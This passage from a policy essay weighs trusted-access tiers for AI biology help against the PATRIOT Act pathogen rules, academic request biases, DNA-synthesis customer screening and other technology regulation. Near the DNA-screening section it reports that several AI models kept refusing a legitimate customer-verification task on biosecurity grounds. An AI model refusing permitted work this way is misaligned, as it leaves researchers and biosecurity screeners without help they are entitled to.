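Researchers said the rules slowed them down. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that some of those interviewed for the study said paperwork had doubled the time their work took. They had also spent research money on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army institute, waited about a month in 1998 for clearance to enter its highest-security laboratory. By 2010, new staff were waiting six to nine months to enter a lower-security one for training, though the Army had added its own requirements. Still, 93.4%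 of investigators in a survey that Morse cites agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

Access rules under the USA PATRIOT Act did not concentrate research in a few rich institutions, an effect that critics of AI tiers might expect from such rules. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports no mass exodus of US scientists and no sign of "gatekeeper" institutions. More institutions took part than before, and new scientists entered the field, although many did not stay. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined in anthrax research but not in Ebola research.

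This is good evidence that formal vetting can coexist with a growing and fairly open field. But the funding surge gave universities a strong reason to put up with the paperwork, and a university asked to sign an AI company's terms for a biologist would get no such funding. The study also counted people who published, so it would miss a student whose university decided not to register.

The security benefit is harder to measure than the cost. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, but we don't know how many there would have been without the rules. There was one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. Investigators concluded that the anthrax spores mailed in 2001 presumably came from a federal laboratory, so someone with legitimate access may have been responsible. Morse accepts that a person with some microbiological training could isolate many of the listed agents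 from nature.

The rules differ from Fable's public default mainly in scope. The original list had 42 pathogens and toxins, and microbiologists could work on everything else without this approval. Anthropic restricts biological research and development as a whole, which means far more people need an exemption. The government also publishes its list and must review it at least every two years. But an AI user doesn't have to build walls or hire guards, so each vetted user should lose less than an anthrax researcher did.

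### Requests decided by affiliation

The pathogen rules set out in writing who could have access. Scientists also control access informally when strangers email to ask them for a paper or dataset. In *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) sent 34,000 such requests from fictional doctoral students to find out what influences the replies.

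The experiment on articles involved 18,000 emailed requests that randomly varied the student's name, country of origin and university. The German student got replies to 14.8% of the emails, compared with 11.4% for the Nigerian student and 10.8% for the Pakistani student. The university's rank, which ranged from the world's top 50 to below 1,000th, made no significant difference.

Affiliation did matter in the experiment on datasets. Across 16,000 requests, students at a South African institution got fewer replies than students at a British one. In an earlier version of the experiment, 24.6% of the people who opened the Pakistani student's email replied when he claimed to be joining New York University, compared with 19.1% when he named LUMS, a university in Lahore. The German student joining New York University got replies from 29.7%, so the better-known university helped about as much as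 the German name. These percentages are less reliable than the article results because they leave out unopened emails, and recipients could see the sender's name before deciding whether to open one.

About a tenth of the replies to dataset requests asked about the student's credentials. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that scientists rely more on affiliation for datasets because sharing data takes more effort and carries more risk. If they are right, people who vet applicants for AI help with pathogens may rely on affiliation even more, since a mistake could be far worse.

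The comparison is loose, however, because the scientists had no criteria to apply and no duty to answer, and most of them ignored the email. Reviewers paid to follow written rules should be more consistent. A developer could check this by taking old applications from a famous university, replacing its name with that of an obscure one that has similar safety arrangements, and asking a second reviewer to decide.

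The bias may also differ between countries. Times Higher Education's *Academics far more likely to reply to elite university students* (2025) describes a separate experiment in which academics in China favoured students from elite universities.

### Checks on people who buy DNA

DNA companies make genetic sequences to order, and a few of these are *sequences of concern*, meaning they could help someone make a dangerous agent such as a pathogen. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) reports that guidance from governments and industry now favours a tiered system. The company verifies every customer's identity, but it checks the legitimacy of the customer and the purpose only when an order contains a sequence of concern.

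Under this system, a geneticist who orders ordinary mouse DNA has to say who she is but never has to justify her research, and a virologist has to justify his only when an order is flagged. An AI developer could copy this by asking for evidence when a question is flagged, instead of requiring an organisation to join a programme in advance. This would be harder to do well, because software can compare a DNA order with known pathogens, but there may be nothing similar to compare a biology question with.

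Companies and guidance differ on buyers who don't belong to an institution. Eurofins Genomics' *Gene Synthesis Safety & Regulatory Compliance* says the company takes steps to ensure that everyone who orders a gene belongs to a bona fide research or diagnostic institution. Voluntary guidance from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, is more flexible. ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists affiliation only "if applicable" and suggests publications, grant numbers or a business licence as other evidence.

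Carter and colleagues describe how IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva, had to adapt its screening forms. In an early draft, IBBIS expected established institutions to provide a biosafety official's approval. It then learned that some reputable laboratories, including some funded by the Institut Pasteur, have no formal approval process. IBBIS now accepts other evidence, such as proof that the organisation legally exists and that it provides safety training. DNA companies also told the team that legitimate scientists in parts of sub-Saharan Africa commonly use personal email accounts, even at well-established universities. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it treats a personal account as a sign that the applicant has no institution.

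Most of these alternatives are still facts about an organisation, so they help start-ups and community laboratories more than they help a biologist working at home. Carter and colleagues don't report how many buyers companies turn away, so we can't estimate coverage from the forms.

The cost of checking customers is better documented. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) compared checks by people and AI models on 41 customer profiles based on real researchers. A person took about 16 minutes to check each customer, which cost $14.04. When the best AI model gathered the information and a person reviewed it, the cost fell to $1.18, and the model was about as accurate as the people.

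At those prices, checking 10,000 individual scientists would cost about $140,000 by hand or $12,000 with AI. These figures exclude any correspondence with the customer. Acelas and colleagues also cite an estimate of £73 for checking a flagged order. At that rate, 10,000 checks would cost £730,000, which a large AI company could afford. The cost of a background check is therefore a poor reason to exclude individuals, though a developer may still worry about who will supervise them.

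Cheap checks can delay legitimate users and miss fraudulent ones. Acelas and colleagues warn that people with little public record, such as early-career researchers and staff at obscure institutions, may face longer reviews. They also tested a made-up company whose web address resembled that of a real Belgian one. Eight of the ten AI set-ups failed to detect the deception, which was similar to Harris's use of a fake letterhead three decades earlier. Several OpenAI and Anthropic models could not be included in the study because they kept refusing the screening task on biosecurity grounds. Overcautious models can therefore obstruct biosecurity work as well as ordinary biology.

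A buyer refused by one DNA company may also be able to try another. Acelas and colleagues reported in July 2026 that no jurisdiction explicitly required DNA companies to screen their customers. *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, calls for a single US standard with real enforcement because people could easily evade a patchwork of state rules. AI developers have the same problem when a blocked user can switch to a competitor's model.

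### Cars, aircraft, medicines and cryptography

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and medicines, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or used. He proposed modelling AI regulation on the US Federal Aviation Administration. The anonymous biologist in the Cremieux post replies that we remember these rules because they lasted, and that few people remember when the United States classed cryptography as a munition.

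The examples differ in what they leave open to the public and in who has to prove something.

| Technology | What the public can do without approval | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Travel as a passenger | Makers show that the car meets safety standards, and drivers pass a test |
| Aircraft | Travel as a passenger | Makers show that the design is safe, and pilots show that they can fly |
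| Medicines | Buy those sold without a prescription | Makers show that the drug is safe and works, and a doctor decides whether the patient needs it |
| Cryptography | Use it within the United States | Exporters obtain a licence |

In Amodei's examples, the heaviest burden falls on the manufacturer, which has to satisfy a regulator before it sells anything. Amodei's proposal was similarly about what developers should have to show before releasing a model. The comparison supports outside testing of Anthropic's claims about danger, but it is of little use in deciding how much biology help an anonymous user should get.

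A driving licence is more like a trusted-access tier, because nobody may drive alone on public roads without one. But people don't need an employer's signature to get a licence, and the driving test measures skill, while AI developers worry mainly about intentions. A prescription is more like an institution vouching for a scientist, but a patient who disagrees with one doctor can see another, while a virologist usually has only one university that can sign for her.

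The biologist also cites the 1978 Airline Deregulation Act, after which competition lowered fares while flying remained safe. The Act removed controls on fares and routes but left safety certification in place, so it doesn't show that safety rules are unnecessary. The biologist accepts that some federal certification of aircraft is probably good.

Cryptography is a better example for the critics. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption, so Americans could use it at home while foreign customers often got deliberately weakened versions, much as Fable passes a biologist's question to a weaker model. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, so much of the use the government worried about could move elsewhere. Honest people also needed encryption to protect their payments and messages. In the earlier formula, diversion and the value of open access were therefore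 both high.

Biology may differ on both counts. A strict default can prevent a lot of harm as long as the alternatives are much worse than the restricted model, and the worst misuse of biology could kill far more people than the misuse of encryption. The comparison with encryption fits better as open-weight models improve. It also shares the flaw that the biologist finds in Amodei's examples, because Amodei chose controls that lasted and the biologist chose one that the government largely abandoned. We can't learn from either choice how often such controls are justified.

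### What the precedents predict for AI tiers

The pathogen rules suggest that the total amount of published biology will not fall noticeably under strict AI defaults. Funding hid any loss after 2002, and better AI tools could hide it now, since even biologists blocked by the limits have better models than they had a year ago. Rising total output would therefore not prove that a developer's limits were harmless.

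Vetted researchers will probably get less done for the same money and time, though it is hard to say how much less. If an Ebola paper cost 1.5 times as much because of the rules, researchers got about two-thirds as many papers from the same budget, which is a friction of roughly 0.34. The anthrax figure implies a friction of 0.73. The table applies both values to the earlier example, in which legitimate restricted work is worth 100 units, open access would do 50 units of harm, coverage is 80% and no misuse goes elsewhere.

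| Assumed friction | Value lost under the strict default | Is the default worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (earlier example) | 28 | Yes |
| 0.34 (Ebola) | 48 | Barely |
| 0.73 (anthrax) | 78 | No |

The true figure for AI is probably nearer the top of the table, because the Ebola and anthrax estimates reflect guards, buildings and a funding surge. Delay is the drawback most likely to apply to AI too. A six-month wait matters even more for an AI model than for a laboratory, because a newer model may have replaced it by the time the researcher gets access.

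Newcomers, scientists with few public records and researchers in poorer countries are the most likely to drop out. Established institutions adapted to the pathogen rules and will probably adapt to AI vetting too. Everyone else may quietly change what they study. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 376 researchers in 76 countries about what happened when they couldn't get the data they needed. In the Global South (here Africa, Latin America and most of Asia), 17% said they had changed the topic of a student's thesis, compared with 8% elsewhere.
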